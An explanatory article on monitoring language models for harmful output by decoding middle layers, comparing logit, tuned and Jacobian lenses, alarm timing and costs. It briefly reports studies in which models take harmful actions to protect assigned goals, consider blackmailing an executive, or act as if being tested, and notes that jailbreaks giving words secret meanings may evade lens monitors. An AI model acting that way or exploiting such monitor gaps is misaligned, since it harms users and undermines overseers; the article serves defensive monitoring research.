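# Early warning of harmful language-model outputs from intermediate-layer decoding

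## What counts as an early warning

A large language model writes one word or word-piece at a time, using a stack of layers to compute each one. Companies that run these models usually add a monitor, separate software that looks for dangerous output such as instructions for making a weapon. Most monitors judge a complete prompt or response, but some newer ones read the model's internal state partway through the layers while the model is still writing. They either decode that state into a provisional guess at the next word or feed it to a probe, a small classifier trained on labelled examples of harmful and harmless text.

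A warning from such a monitor can be early in two senses. It can be early in depth, meaning that the monitor takes its reading partway through the computation of a single word, for example after 16 of 32 layers. This is easy to arrange and gains a few milliseconds. A warning can also be early in time, meaning that it comes before the model has produced the first harmful word of its response. Safety teams usually want this second kind, which requires predicting text that does not exist yet.

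### How a transformer produces a token

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer first splits its input into tokens, the words and word-pieces of its vocabulary. ("Colosseum" takes four in one of Meta's Llama models, as Lincroft, Chan and colleagues note in *PatchLens* (2026).) It then turns each token into a vector, a list of typically several thousand numbers, and passes the vectors up through the layers. Each layer has two parts. Attention brings in information from other positions in the text, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) then transforms the vector at each position separately. Both parts add their output to the vector, and the running total at each position is the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the inner workings of neural networks, write the update at layer ℓ as follows, leaving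 out some rescaling:

*h*′(ℓ) = *h*(ℓ−1) + Attn(*h*(ℓ−1))

*h*(ℓ) = *h*′(ℓ) + MLP(*h*′(ℓ))

The vector after layer 16 is the original token vector plus everything the first 16 layers added. It has the same number of dimensions as the vector after layer 32, so one can try to decode it before the later layers run.

After the last layer, an unembedding matrix turns the vector into one score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function converts these scores into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each score and dividing each result by their sum. In a three-token vocabulary, scores of 2, 1 and 0 give probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The software draws a token from these probabilities, appends it to the text and runs all the layers again for the next token.

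A language model can attend only to the text so far, so any information in the residual stream at the fiftieth token about the rest of the response comes from that text and the model's training. Because tokens are usually sampled at random, the same state can lead to several different continuations.

### Fewer layers or fewer tokens

Suppose a model has 32 layers and takes 20 milliseconds per token, spread evenly over the layers. The first harmful token in its response is token 120, which the model computes between 2,380 and 2,400 milliseconds after the start. A monitor that reads layer 16 during this computation can raise an alarm at 2,390 milliseconds, 10 milliseconds sooner than a monitor that waits for the last layer. A monitor that reads only the last layer but predicts at token 70 that the response will become harmful can raise an alarm at 1,400 milliseconds, one second before the harmful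 token is ready.

Measured timings are of the same order. In *Predict, Don't React*, Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues (2026) measured 9.8 milliseconds per token for a Llama model with 8 billion parameters and 99.2 for one with 70 billion. A reading at half depth would therefore come about 5 milliseconds earlier in the smaller model and 50 milliseconds earlier in the larger one.

The alarm at layer 16 also precedes the harmful token, by half of one token's computation, but a server can get the same protection by holding each token until a check has finished. Amazon's Bedrock service does this by default. Its guardrails buffer chunks of the response and scan them before the user sees them, which adds some delay, according to AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content*. OpenAI's *Streaming vs Blocking* describes a default in which every check finishes before any output appears,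 and a faster mode that streams text to the user immediately but risks exposing unsafe content.

Guard models that read only the text can add little delay. Those built by Kavumba and colleagues took between 2.4 and 9.5 milliseconds per decision. If a guard takes less time per decision than the generator takes per token, its verdict on one token arrives before the next token is due. A guard that needed 25 milliseconds would let roughly one extra token through if the generator took 20 milliseconds per token. The guard was faster than the generator in all the measured pairings, though in the closest one it took 0.97 times as long.

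The other obvious candidate for an advantage of reading an intermediate layer is saved computation, but a system saves computation only if it stops before running the upper layers. The *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026), from Ant Group's Sing Team, reports that its probe adds less than 0.5% overhead to serving a model, even though it reads a shallow, a middle and a deep layer together. The overhead is low because the probe reuses vectors that the model computes anyway, and a probe on the last layer alone would have the same advantage. Stopping halfway through the layers saves half of a forward pass, which hardly matters for one token but might for a prompt of many thousands of tokens.

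A middle layer may also carry a cleaner signal. *Detection Is Not Early Warning* (De Negri, Sartori and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier evidence that simple classifiers, or probes, often detect a property best in the middle of the network. Its own best probes on unmodified models were at layer 15 in two models and layer 5 in a third, all with 32 layers. But later layers can still overwrite what a middle layer holds.

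### Two kinds of commitment

Claims that a model has "already decided" by some middle layer tend to run two different events together.

One kind of early warning is commitment to the next token. A lens (any method that decodes a middle-layer vector into scores over the vocabulary) gives a top token after every layer. The prediction depth is the layer after which that top token no longer changes, and it can be very late. In a workshop that Lincroft and colleagues ran, a participant gave a Llama model the pattern "man: woman, king: queen, actor: actress, pilot:" and found "steward" ranking high in several middle layers, but the final layer's top token was "co", presumably the start of "copilot". Even when the top token has stopped changing, it is only the most likely one, and random sampling may pick another.

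The other is commitment to a harmful response, which is a property of the text so far. It is complete once the harm has begun, and close to complete as soon as nearly every continuation leads to harm. For a given prompt and the first *t* tokens of a response, Kavumba and colleagues define a value *V* as the expected harm score, from 0 to 1, of the finished response, averaged over plausible continuations. To estimate it, they sample 16 continuations, four from each of four models, have a judge model score each result, and take the mean. If 12 of the 16 scored 1 and the others 0, the estimate would be 0.75. A response that has only announced the first step in building a bomb would already get a high value, although it contains no instructions. A value near 1 means that a model will almost certainly go on to produce harm unless the server cuts it off.

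*V* need not rise smoothly. *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs* (2026) describes a joke that turns toxic, in which the expected toxicity given each successive prefix stays at 0 for a while, goes to 0.1, jumps to 0.7 and ends at 1. *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (2024) hypothesizes more generally that replacing a single token with a probable alternative can change the outcome of everything after it, even though most tokens affect only the surface of the text. When harm depends on such a token, a monitor can give at best a probability of harm beforehand, because the token has not yet been sampled.

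*Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals* (2026) describes an experiment in which a model first gives an answer token that stands for either the harmful course or refusal, then makes a single tool call in a sandbox that either carries out the harm or declines it. The researchers also inserted the answer token themselves to see what follows a choice the model rarely makes. The model took the harmful action about 98% of the time after a harmful token and about 3% of the time after a refusal token. Once the token was known, knowing which conflict the model faced added almost nothing to the prediction. The harm occurs only with the tool call, so a monitor that reads the token still has time to act. However, the experiment allows only two courses of action, and free-form text will probably seldom divide so clearly into harm and refusal.

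The next token can be settled before it is clear whether the response will be harmful, and the reverse can also happen. The next token may be settled as "Sure" by layer 12 while most continuations of "Sure" are still harmless. Halfway through a recipe for a nerve agent, further harm is almost certain, but the choice between "then" and "next" may stay open until the last layer. Finding that top tokens settle by layer 20 is therefore not evidence of how early anyone can foresee a harmful response.

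### Where the harm starts

To tell whether an alarm came before the harm, someone has to mark where the harm starts. De Negri and colleagues define the onset of a failure as the position of its first token. They study responses that fall into endless repetition, where a reader can usually identify the first token of the loop, but the start of harmful content is harder to identify.

*From Judgment to Interference* (2025) introduced FineHarm, a dataset of 29,000 prompt-response pairs with labels on individual tokens. According to the Sing Team, a language model first judged whole sentences, and a simple rule then marked the content words of the harmful ones. The team checked the labels by hand, found substantial noise, and argues that a token seldom has a stable label apart from its context. For its own benchmark, the team had a language model judge the response up to the end of each sentence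 in turn. The onset is the start of the sentence that first makes the text unsafe.

Kavumba and colleagues count an alarm as on time if it comes by the end of the flagged sentence, because such a sentence typically opens with neutral wording. An alarm in the middle of the sentence is therefore on time by their convention but after the onset by the Sing Team's, so lead times from studies with different conventions cannot be compared directly.

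By either convention, the onset tends to come early. Kavumba and colleagues tested timing on 813 unsafe responses, and in 91% of them the flagged sentence is the first one. In those cases, a monitor has only the prompt and at most a few tokens to use before the onset. Early onset also weakens tests, because a classifier that only reacts to a harmful question will appear to have detected harm in the answer.

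Agents are models that act through tools such as a command line or an email account, so they can do harm through actions as well as text. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) covers harmful goals split into smaller requests. It records two onsets for each such run, the request at which the goal becomes achievable and the first concretely harmful action, such as unauthorised access, which often comes several requests earlier. Searching public sources and drafting a message that the agent never sends do not count as harmful. The useful text for a monitor to check is what the agent writes immediately before a tool call, because a flag raised there can still prevent the action.

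### The three jobs of a monitor

De Negri and colleagues distinguish three tasks for a monitor. Response classification means classifying the whole text after the model has stopped writing. Failure detection means raising an alarm after the harm or other failure has started, while early warning requires the alarm to come before it starts.

A monitor that runs during generation may detect harm rather than forecast it. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes one guard model that judges finished responses and another that labels each token safe, unsafe or controversial as it appears. The streaming version learns to find the first point where the text is already unsafe, so even an immediate alarm is a detection. The StreamGuard models of Kavumba and colleagues instead learn to estimate *V*, which is a forecast.

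Detecting harmful output after it has started is often good enough. The first line of a weapon recipe may be useless without the rest, so cutting the response there prevents most of the harm. But detection doesn't help if the model has already taken an action that nobody can undo.

What counts as a mistake also depends on the monitor's job. The Sing Team's benchmark lowers a monitor's score for raising an alarm during the safe opening of a response, even if the response later turns harmful. When the response does turn harmful, the scheme of De Negri and colleagues counts that early alarm as a success. Both treat an alarm as false if the response stays harmless to the end, such as a polite refusal of a dangerous request.

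### Counting hits and false alarms

Suppose a monitor gives each of 210 responses a high, middle or low score for danger.

| Score | Harmful responses | Harmless responses |
|---|---|---|
| High | 6 | 10 |
| Middle | 3 | 20 |
| Low | 1 | 170 |
| Total | 10 | 200 |

If only high scores raise an alarm, the monitor catches 6 of the 10 harmful responses, a true-positive rate of 60%, and flags 10 of the 200 harmless ones, a false-alarm rate of 5%. If middle scores also raise an alarm, the true-positive rate rises to 90% and the false-alarm rate to 15%. When only high scores count, 6 of the 16 alarms are correct, and that share falls as harmful responses become rarer.

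A false-alarm rate means little without its unit, such as per token or per response. A monitor that checks every token and wrongly flags one harmless token in a thousand would raise a false alarm on about 39% of harmless 500-token responses, assuming its errors were independent.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, summarizes performance across all thresholds. It is the chance that a random harmful case scores above a random harmless one, with ties counting as half. The table holds 10 × 200 = 2,000 such pairs. Each of the six high-scoring harmful responses scores above 190 harmless ones and ties with 10, which gives 6 × 195 = 1,170. The three middle ones add 3 × 180 = 540, and the low one adds 85. The total is 1,795 out of 2,000, an AUROC of 0.90, where 0.5 is random guessing and 1 is perfect.

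That calculation does not depend on when the score rose. In the repetition study of De Negri and colleagues, a rule that fires only on the last token of a response that has hit the length limit reached an AUROC above 0.99, although it can never give a warning in advance. They also cite the Epic Sepsis Model, which scores hospital patients for signs of a dangerous reaction to infection. Its AUROC was 0.87 over all predictions, 0.62 on those made before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and 0.47 on those made before clinicians had ordered a first test or treatment. The last figure is slightly worse than guessing, which suggests that the model was partly reacting to what doctors already suspected.

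## How to decode a prediction from a middle layer

A lens can decode a prediction from a middle layer without any labelled examples of harm. It either skips the remaining layers or replaces them with a simple approximation, then applies the model's own unembedding matrix. The logit lens skips them. The tuned lens replaces them with a map trained to imitate the model's final prediction, and the Jacobian lens uses their average effect on small changes to the middle layer's vector. The choice of lens matters for a monitor because the three can show different words at the same layer of the same model.

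### The logit lens

The oldest method comes from a blog post, *interpreting GPT* (2020), whose author writes as nostalgebraist. The formula is

LogitLens(*h*(ℓ)) = softmax(*W* · norm(*h*(ℓ)))

Here *W* is the unembedding matrix, and norm is the rescaling that the model applies to every vector just before unembedding. After the last layer, the formula gives the model's output. At earlier layers of GPT-2, it gave guesses that were often wrong but sensible. For the text "GPT-3, an aut", the lens showed "oreceptor" partway through the layers and "oregressive" later.

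nostalgebraist's explanation for why this works at all is that each layer only adds to the residual stream, and that training favours many small additions over a few large ones. The vector therefore tends to keep the same coordinates all the way up. But nothing forces it to. A network could rotate the vector at every layer, allow for the rotation in its later computations, and write exactly the same text, while the logit lens showed nonsense. The method assumes, as *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) notes, that a concept in a middle layer already lies along the direction it will have at the output.

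A very small model shows what happens when that assumption fails. Its vocabulary has three words, "bread", "bomb" and "song", its residual stream has two numbers, and it has no normalization. The unembedding matrix uses the first number as the score for "bread" and the second as the score for "bomb", and it always gives "song" a score of 0. After some middle layer, the vector is (2, 1). The logit lens therefore scores the words 2, 1 and 0, which gives "bread" a probability of 0.67, "bomb" 0.24 and "song" 0.09.

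Now suppose that the later layers of this model always swap the two numbers. A lens that corrects for the swap first multiplies the vector by the matrix

*A* = [0 1; 1 0]

and gets (1, 2). Its probabilities are 0.24 for "bread" and 0.67 for "bomb", which is also what the model itself will output. A monitor using the logit lens would have seen a baking recipe.

The usual measure of such a disagreement is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If *P* is the model's final distribution and *Q* the lens's, then

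KL(*P* ‖ *Q*) = Σ *P*(*v*) log₂(*P*(*v*) / *Q*(*v*))

where the sum runs over the vocabulary. In the example it is 0 for the corrected lens and about 0.61 bits for the logit lens.

The error can be much larger in real models. In *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) averaged the logit lens's probabilities over a large sample of text in the open model GPT-Neo-2.7B, and did the same for the model's own output. The two averages would match if the lens's errors cancelled out, but they differed by 4 to 5 bits at most layers. A gap of 4 bits means that the lens gives a typical token in the model's output about a sixteenth of the probability it should have. By the same measure, the outputs of a 160-million-parameter model and a 12-billion-parameter model from the same family differed by only 0.0068 bits.

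This bias is a problem for a monitor because it affects particular words. If the lens scores "kill" too high at layer 12, it will do so on harmless text too. A developer can partly correct for this by comparing each word's score with its usual score at that layer, but only if the lens's output is meaningful. Belrose and colleagues found that in more than half the layers of two other open models, BLOOM and OPT 125M, the top token was often the one the model had just read. nostalgebraist had also tried keeping the model's last layer and skipping only the ones before it, but this only partly fixed the lens's output on GPT-Neo.

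### The tuned lens

Belrose and colleagues proposed learning the correction from data. For each layer they train a translator, which consists of a matrix *A*(ℓ) and a vector *b*(ℓ):

TunedLens(*h*(ℓ)) = softmax(*W* · norm(*A*(ℓ)*h*(ℓ) + *b*(ℓ)))

The vector compensates for what the later layers add on average, and the matrix corrects for changes of coordinates such as the swap above. Training starts with *A* as the identity matrix and *b* as zero, which is the logit lens. It then adjusts both to minimize the KL divergence between the model's final prediction and the lens's, averaged over ordinary text, while the model stays frozen. Training needs no labels because the model's own output is the target.

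Training the translators for a small model takes little compute. It takes 250 steps of about 262,000 tokens each, or 66 million tokens in all, and the released code could train a full set in under an hour on a machine with eight A40 graphics processors (GPUs). The tuned lenses had far less bias than the logit lens and predicted the final output better in every model family the team tried, including those where the logit lens had failed. Causal tests also suggested that the tuned lens relies largely on the same features as the model.

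A developer who fine-tunes a model may not need to retrain the lens. Belrose and colleagues applied a lens trained on LLaMA 13B to Vicuna 13B, a chat model fine-tuned from LLaMA. On chat data, they found no significant difference between this lens and one trained on Vicuna, and on general text the KL divergence rose by at most 0.3 bits per byte. They tested only one pair of models, from 2023, and heavier fine-tuning could change the representations more.

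The main weakness of the tuned lens is that it is trained to match the model's final next-token prediction, so it can miss the intermediate steps that lead there. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) compared lenses on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. One prompt has the answer "red", which the model can reach only by first inferring that the text is about Mars. The tuned lens showed "red" from 38% of the way up the network, and "Mars" only at lower ranks in some layers. On a poem, it showed whitespace because the next token was a line break or space. This makes the tuned lens suitable for predicting the next token, but not much help for detecting whether the model's computation involves nerve agents.

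In the first third of the layers, the learned matrix was close to the identity, and almost all of the lens's advantage over the logit lens came from the vector *b*, which is the same for every text. In the three-word model, a *b* of (0, 4) with no swap would turn (2, 1) into (2, 5) and put "bomb" on top. It would also put "bomb" on top for (3, 0) and (0, 0). A lens like that can match the model's output fairly well on average by favouring common tokens, while carrying no information about the particular text. A low average KL divergence at an early layer is therefore weak evidence that a monitor can use that layer.

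### The Jacobian lens

The Jacobian lens, which Gurnee and colleagues published in July 2026, is built on a different question: if the middle-layer vector changed slightly, what would the model become more likely to say? For a single prompt the answer is a Jacobian, a matrix whose entry in row *i* and column *j* gives the change in the *i*-th number of the final vector per unit of change in the *j*-th number of the middle-layer vector. In the three-word model it is the swap matrix. In a real model it varies from prompt to prompt, so the method takes an average:

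*J*(ℓ) = E[∂*h*(final, *t*′) / ∂*h*(ℓ, *t*)]

JacobianLens(*h*(ℓ)) = softmax(*W* · norm(*J*(ℓ)*h*(ℓ)))

The average E is over prompts, positions *t*, and all positions *t*′ from *t* onwards. Replacing *J*(ℓ) with the identity matrix gives the logit lens.

Because *t*′ includes later positions, a high score for a word means that vectors like this one tend to make the model say that word now or later. Of the three lenses, this one comes closest to giving a warning that is early in time. But the score doesn't show when the model will say the word, and the model may never say it. When the team asked Sonnet 4.5 to count to five while introspecting, the lens showed "halfway" and "done", which appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer.

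Fitting the lens requires no training, only backpropagation, which computes how a network's output depends on its earlier values. A developer runs a prompt through the model, picks one of the *d* numbers in the final vector, and works backwards from it. This gives one row of the Jacobian for every layer at once. A model with *d* = 8,192 therefore needs 8,192 backward passes per prompt, although software can run them in batches. Gurnee and colleagues used 1,000 prompts of 128 tokens, but found that 10 were enough to beat the other two lenses on their tests. According to *U-Space* (2026), a study of uncertainty in language models, the suggested number in the reference code is about 100, which would mean some 800,000 backward passes on short texts at *d* = 8,192. The fit is specific to one checkpoint of one model, so a developer should expect to repeat it after further training.

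One of the lens's known defects is that its output is noisy and mostly impossible to interpret in roughly the first third of the layers. Gurnee and colleagues do not know whether this is because those layers hold nothing the model could put into words, or because the averaged matrix is too crude to account for so many later layers. In practice, people read from later layers. *U-Space* always reads at two-thirds of the depth, for example layer 40 of 60.

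Averaging also loses information. Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, point out that an average of many Jacobians may not behave like any one of them. They show that the average favours directions with a large effect on the output, provided that the effect is steady over later positions and similar across contexts. Directions whose effect depends on context partly cancel out. Their example is the instruction "today is opposite day", which changes how a model has to process everything that follows. Jailbreaks that give ordinary words a secret meaning seem similar, so it would be worth testing the lens on them.

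*Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) gives a more favourable account, in which the averaged Jacobian approximates the best possible linear readout. The approximation is good when the vectors are roughly Gaussian and the later layers are not too nonlinear, and the paper works out the error terms for when these conditions fail. Ostrow and colleagues object to such arguments because the vectors inside transformers are known to be far from Gaussian, with a few enormous values. This dispute over why the lens works does not affect the tests in which it did work, but it makes it harder to predict where the lens will fail.

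The restriction to single tokens is probably the lens's most inconvenient defect for a safety monitor. The lens has one direction per vocabulary entry, so it can show only concepts that have a one-token name. In a test scenario in which Claude considers blackmailing an executive, the lens showed the fragments "black" and "ext", and someone had to recognize which words they came from. Putting "black" on a watch list would work badly because the word is also common in harmless contexts.

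Gurnee and colleagues offer a partial remedy, the template lens. For each of about 12,700 common words, they had Claude write short passages that stop just before the word would naturally appear, then averaged the model's middle-layer vectors at the stopping points. After a statistical correction for what all the passages have in common, the average gives a direction for the whole word. On the blackmail scenario, the template lens showed "blackmail" directly. But it needs a few hundred forward passes per word, someone has to choose the words in advance, and, like the tuned lens, it sometimes skips ahead to the answer. A few words also ranked near the top on many transcripts where they were irrelevant, so the team deleted them. These drawbacks seem acceptable for a list of a few hundred dangerous terms.

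### Which lens to use

The ranking of the three lenses depends on the test. Gurnee and colleagues measured how well each lens predicts the model's own next token at every layer. The tuned lens was best throughout, as expected from its training. The Jacobian lens was worse than even the logit lens at most layers.

They then assembled six sets of prompts that require an intermediate concept found in neither the prompt nor the predicted output, such as an intermediate result in arithmetic. For each prompt they checked whether the concept appeared among a lens's top tokens at any layer. Here the Jacobian lens did best on all six sets and the tuned lens did worst. On two of the sets, where the next token was a full stop or a line break, the tuned lens almost never recovered the concept. The logit lens did almost as well as the Jacobian lens on two sets and much worse on the other four.

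The tuned lens suits questions about the next token, such as when a prediction settles or whether the model could stop early, while the Jacobian lens is better for questions about content. Barez and colleagues make a similar distinction between what the model is about to predict and what it is computing. The logit lens is a reasonable first try in the upper layers of a model on which it works, since it needs no setup. Gurnee and colleagues say they find it very useful in practice.

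These tests measure only hit rates, because every prompt in the six sets was built to contain the concept. A monitor also has to be tested for false positives, such as "poison" appearing among the top tokens while the model processes a soup recipe. A lens that surfaces more concepts could also surface more irrelevant ones, and the only way to find out is to run it on harmless text from the intended application.

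### Training lenses for a large model

Belrose and colleagues trained tuned lenses on models with up to 20 billion parameters. For larger models, the size of the translators becomes a problem. A full matrix has *d*² entries, or 67 million for *d* = 8,192, so one lens per layer in an 80-layer model requires 5.4 billion entries.

Pettyjohn, Sakarvadia and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale*, reduce this with a method called OmniLens. It restricts the matrix to the identity plus a correction of low rank:

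*A*(ℓ) = *I* + (α/*r*) · *B*(ℓ)*C*(ℓ)

*B* has *d* rows and *r* columns, *C* has *r* rows and *d* columns, and α is a fixed scale. Including the vector *b*, the translator has 2*dr* + *d* parameters instead of *d*² + *d*. With *r* = 64 and *d* = 8,192, that is about 1.06 million instead of 67 million.

The saving allowed the team to train 482 lenses on the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3. Each of the 80 layers has six lenses, which read attention and MLP activations as well as the residual stream, and there is one more at each end of the network. Together, the lenses have 509 million parameters, less than a tenth of what full matrices would need for the residual stream alone. Training took about 1,440 GPU-hours, equivalent to about 360 hours on a machine with four A100 GPUs. The team also ran eight training steps on a 405-billion-parameter model, which showed that the procedure runs at that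 size but did not produce a finished lens.

The low-rank lens is less accurate than a full-rank lens, especially in the early layers, where a depth-early monitor would read. On GPT-2 Small, which has 12 layers, the top tokens of the rank-64 and full-rank lenses matched at 57% of positions in the first layer, 89% in the last, and 70% on average across all layers.

Memory is a separate problem, because during training every lens has to score the whole vocabulary at every position. OmniLens can reduce memory use by computing the KL divergence over only the model's most likely tokens. On GPT-2 Small, keeping the top 512 cut peak memory from 16.3 to 4.8 gigabytes and hardly affected the last layer, but the average divergence in the first four layers rose from 1.02 to 1.63. A variant that keeps the top 256 and adds 256 random others limited the divergence in those four layers to 1.06 and used 8.2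 gigabytes. Pettyjohn and colleagues recommend this variant for comparing layers throughout the network, as a developer would do to find the earliest usable layer.

Reading more components does not reveal which of them cause a behaviour. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the team ranked types of component by how many toxic words the lenses showed in each, and by how much modifying each type reduced toxicity. The two rankings were negatively correlated (−0.43). MLP outputs showed the least toxicity, but modifying them reduced the model's toxicity the most. A monitor can still use whichever component shows the harm most clearly, but that component may not cause it.

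### What a reading costs

Once a lens exists, its running cost follows from the sizes of the matrices. Multiplying a vector of length *d* by a *d* × *d* matrix takes about 2*d*² operations, one multiplication and one addition per entry. Unembedding the result takes 2*dV*, where *V* is the size of the vocabulary. A full reading at one layer and one position therefore costs

2*d*² + 2*dV* = 2*d*(*d* + *V*)

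A standard transformer layer has about 12*d*² weights, 4*d*² in attention and 8*d*² in the MLP, so it takes about 24*d*² operations per token. With *L* layers, the forward pass costs 24*Ld*². This ignores the model's own unembedding and the part of attention that grows with the length of the text, both of which would make the lens look slightly cheaper. The relative cost of one reading is

2*d*(*d* + *V*) / 24*Ld*² = (*d* + *V*) / 12*Ld*

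For GPT-2 Medium, with *d* = 1,024, *L* = 24 and *V* = 50,257, the ratio is 51,281 / 294,912, or 17%. For a model with *d* = 8,192, *L* = 80 and *V* = 128,000, roughly the dimensions of the 70-billion-parameter Llama, it is 1.7%.

| Reading at every token | GPT-2 Medium | *d* = 8,192, *L* = 80 |
|---|---|---|
| Whole vocabulary, one layer | 17% | 1.7% |
| Whole vocabulary, five layers | 87% | 8.7% |
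| Whole vocabulary, all layers | 417% | 139% |
| 1,000 words, five layers | 1.7% | 0.06% |

On the small model, almost all of the decoding computation goes into scoring every token in the vocabulary. The extra matrix in the tuned or Jacobian lens adds only 0.35% of a forward pass per layer, so speed is little reason to prefer the logit lens. Decoding takes a smaller share of a forward pass in large models because their vocabularies have grown much less than the rest of the network. These figures are operation counts, and the delay a user notices also depends on how well the server schedules the extra work alongside the rest.

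### Scoring a watch list

The last row of the table is so cheap because a monitor seldom needs the whole vocabulary. Suppose it watches for *C* chosen words. If *w* is the unembedding vector of one of them, then its score before normalization is

*w* · (*J*(ℓ)*h*(ℓ)) = (*J*(ℓ)ᵀ*w*) · *h*(ℓ)

The vector *J*(ℓ)ᵀ*w* does not depend on the text, so the developer can compute it once and store it. Each score takes one dot product, about 2*d* operations. Scoring *C* words at *K* layers takes about 2*CKd* operations, or *CK* / (12*Ld*) of a forward pass. For 1,000 words and five layers on GPT-2 Medium, this fraction is 5,000 / 294,912, or 1.7%.

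The shortcut skips the normalization step, so a long vector will get high scores for many words. Gurnee and colleagues sometimes use cosine similarity instead, which divides out the lengths of both vectors. One can also compute *J*(ℓ)*h*(ℓ) and normalize it properly, which adds another 1.7% for five layers on GPT-2 Medium and still leaves the total far below one reading of the whole vocabulary.

Applying a softmax to the watch list alone gives probabilities that don't show whether any watched word is likely in context. Suppose the list is "bomb", "poison" and "weapon", and a question about gardening gives them scores of −6, −8 and −9. All three words are very unlikely here, but softmax makes their probabilities add up to 1, so "bomb" gets 0.84, "poison" 0.11 and "weapon" 0.04. A request for help with a bomb might give scores of 6, 4 and 3, and the probabilities would be exactly the same,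 because softmax depends only on the differences between scores. A monitor that raises an alarm at 0.8 would flag both. Even a harmless text always has a highest-scoring watched word, and the probability of that word tends to be higher when the list is shorter.

There are two ways around this. One is to compare each raw score or cosine with a threshold for that word and layer, which the developer sets using harmless text. The other is to take the softmax over the whole vocabulary and add up the probability of the watched words, which requires the full computation shown in the table. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) uses the second approach to look for signs that a model suspects it is being tested. The researchers measured the probability on several fixed lists of words, including a control list, and calculated how well each list separated cases in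 which the model behaved as if it were being tested from cases in which it did not. They also fixed the range of layers before looking at the labels. Someone who tries many lists and layers and keeps the best will usually find one that looks good by chance.

Scores from different layers are not necessarily on the same scale. *Gathered, Not Admitted* (2026) shows that one can rescale the residual stream by a different factor at each layer without changing what the network computes, because the Jacobian matrices change size to compensate. The length of a stored word vector therefore does not measure how strongly a layer represents the word. The paper instead uses the word's rank in the vocabulary, which rescaling does not affect, but this again requires scoring every token. Another common measure, the word's weight when one rebuilds the vector from a few lens directions, correlated only loosely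 with rank (0.24). Two monitors with the same lens and watch list could therefore often disagree about whether a concept is present if they used different measures.

Even a well-calibrated score responds to topics as well as intentions. Gurnee and colleagues told Claude models to copy an unrelated sentence while either thinking about a concept or ignoring it. Without any instruction, the concept almost never appeared in the lens. Telling the models to ignore it made it appear some of the time, and with some wordings, just mentioning the concept had nearly as much effect as asking them to concentrate on it. A request for a thriller plot with no bombs may well trigger a watch list that contains "bomb".

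## When a prediction settles on its way through the layers

A developer who wants to read layer 16 of 32 needs to know how often a lens's top prediction there matches the model's final prediction. In the open models that researchers have measured, words such as "the" often become the top prediction in early layers, while nouns and verbs usually do so well past the middle. Some top predictions still change in the last few layers.

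### Measuring when a prediction settles

Suppose a six-layer model knows only the words "bread", "bomb" and "song", and a lens gives these probabilities on one text:

| Layer | "bread" | "bomb" | "song" | KL from final output (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.93 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.08 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.21 |
| 4 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| 5 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
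| 6 | 0.25 | 0.65 | 0.10 | 0 |

The model's final top word, "bomb", first ranks highest at layer 2, but "bread" overtakes it at layer 3, so the prediction depth is 4. The divergence from the final distribution stays below 0.05 bits only from layer 5 onward. Layers 2, 4 and 5 are all reasonable answers to when the model settled on "bomb", so two papers can report different layers for the same model because they use different measures.

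All three numbers also can be computed only after the last layer has run. "Bomb" is the top prediction at layers 2 and 4 with the same probability, 0.50, so a monitor could not tell from those values that the prediction has settled only at layer 4. The measures are useful for choosing a layer in advance, on test data. A monitor can, however, track the rank of a chosen word as each layer runs, whatever the model ends up writing. In this example, "bomb" ranks third at layer 1, first at layer 2, second at layer 3, and first from layer 4 on.

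The layer at which a prediction appears to settle also depends on the lens. Belrose and colleagues compared prediction depth with the training step after which the model's answer to a question stopped changing, expecting harder questions to take more training and more layers. They used Pythia 12B, an open model, and 11 multiple-choice tasks. With the tuned lens, the rank correlation was positive on every task, ranging from 0.16 to 0.66. With the logit lens, it was lower on eight of the 11 tasks and negative on two. On a task about whether two questions mean the same thing, the correlation was 0.59 with the tuned lens and −0.34 with the logit lens, which would suggest that the model settles harder questions of this kind in earlier layers.

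Sometimes the choice of lens matters much less. *MicroLens* (2026), which describes a viewer for lens readings, reports a test in which the 34-layer model Gemma-3-4B-it was given a question whose answer is Canberra. At the question mark, the Jacobian lens ranked "Canberra" top from layer 25 onward, and the logit lens did so from layer 27.

### Which words settle early

The broadest evidence comes from perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words a prediction is spread across. Belrose and colleagues found that the perplexity of decoded predictions falls with depth, so each layer tends to give a better prediction than the one before it. But this is an average over many tokens, and the prediction for a single token may not improve steadily.

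In a 12-layer model examined in *Darkness Visible* (2026), some predictions settled much earlier than others, which an average over tokens hides. After "Abraham", the word "Lincoln" was the top prediction from the first layer, while "second", in a text about the speed of light, became the top prediction only in the last. Over 204,800 tokens, the tuned lens's top prediction was correct 9.0% of the time after the first layer, 16.2% after the sixth and 29.7% after the ninth. The paper also reports the share of tokens for which the correct word first became the top prediction at each layer, and these shares add up to 34.3% by the ninth. For at least 4.6% of all tokens, the correct word was therefore the top prediction at an earlier layer but no longer was at the ninth.

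In *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025) studied which words settle early by applying tuned lenses to four open models as they continued Wikipedia passages. After the first layer of Pythia 6.9B, more than 75% of the top predictions were among the ten most frequent tokens in the language, compared with 33% of the final predictions. About 80% of those early predictions changed before the output. When the first layer ranked a rarer word highest, that prediction was almost always wrong.

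In both Pythia 6.9B and Llama 3 8B, which have 32 layers, words like "the" first became the top prediction at around layer 5 on average. Nouns, verbs and adjectives first did so closer to layer 20. The order was the same for the last time a word became the top prediction.

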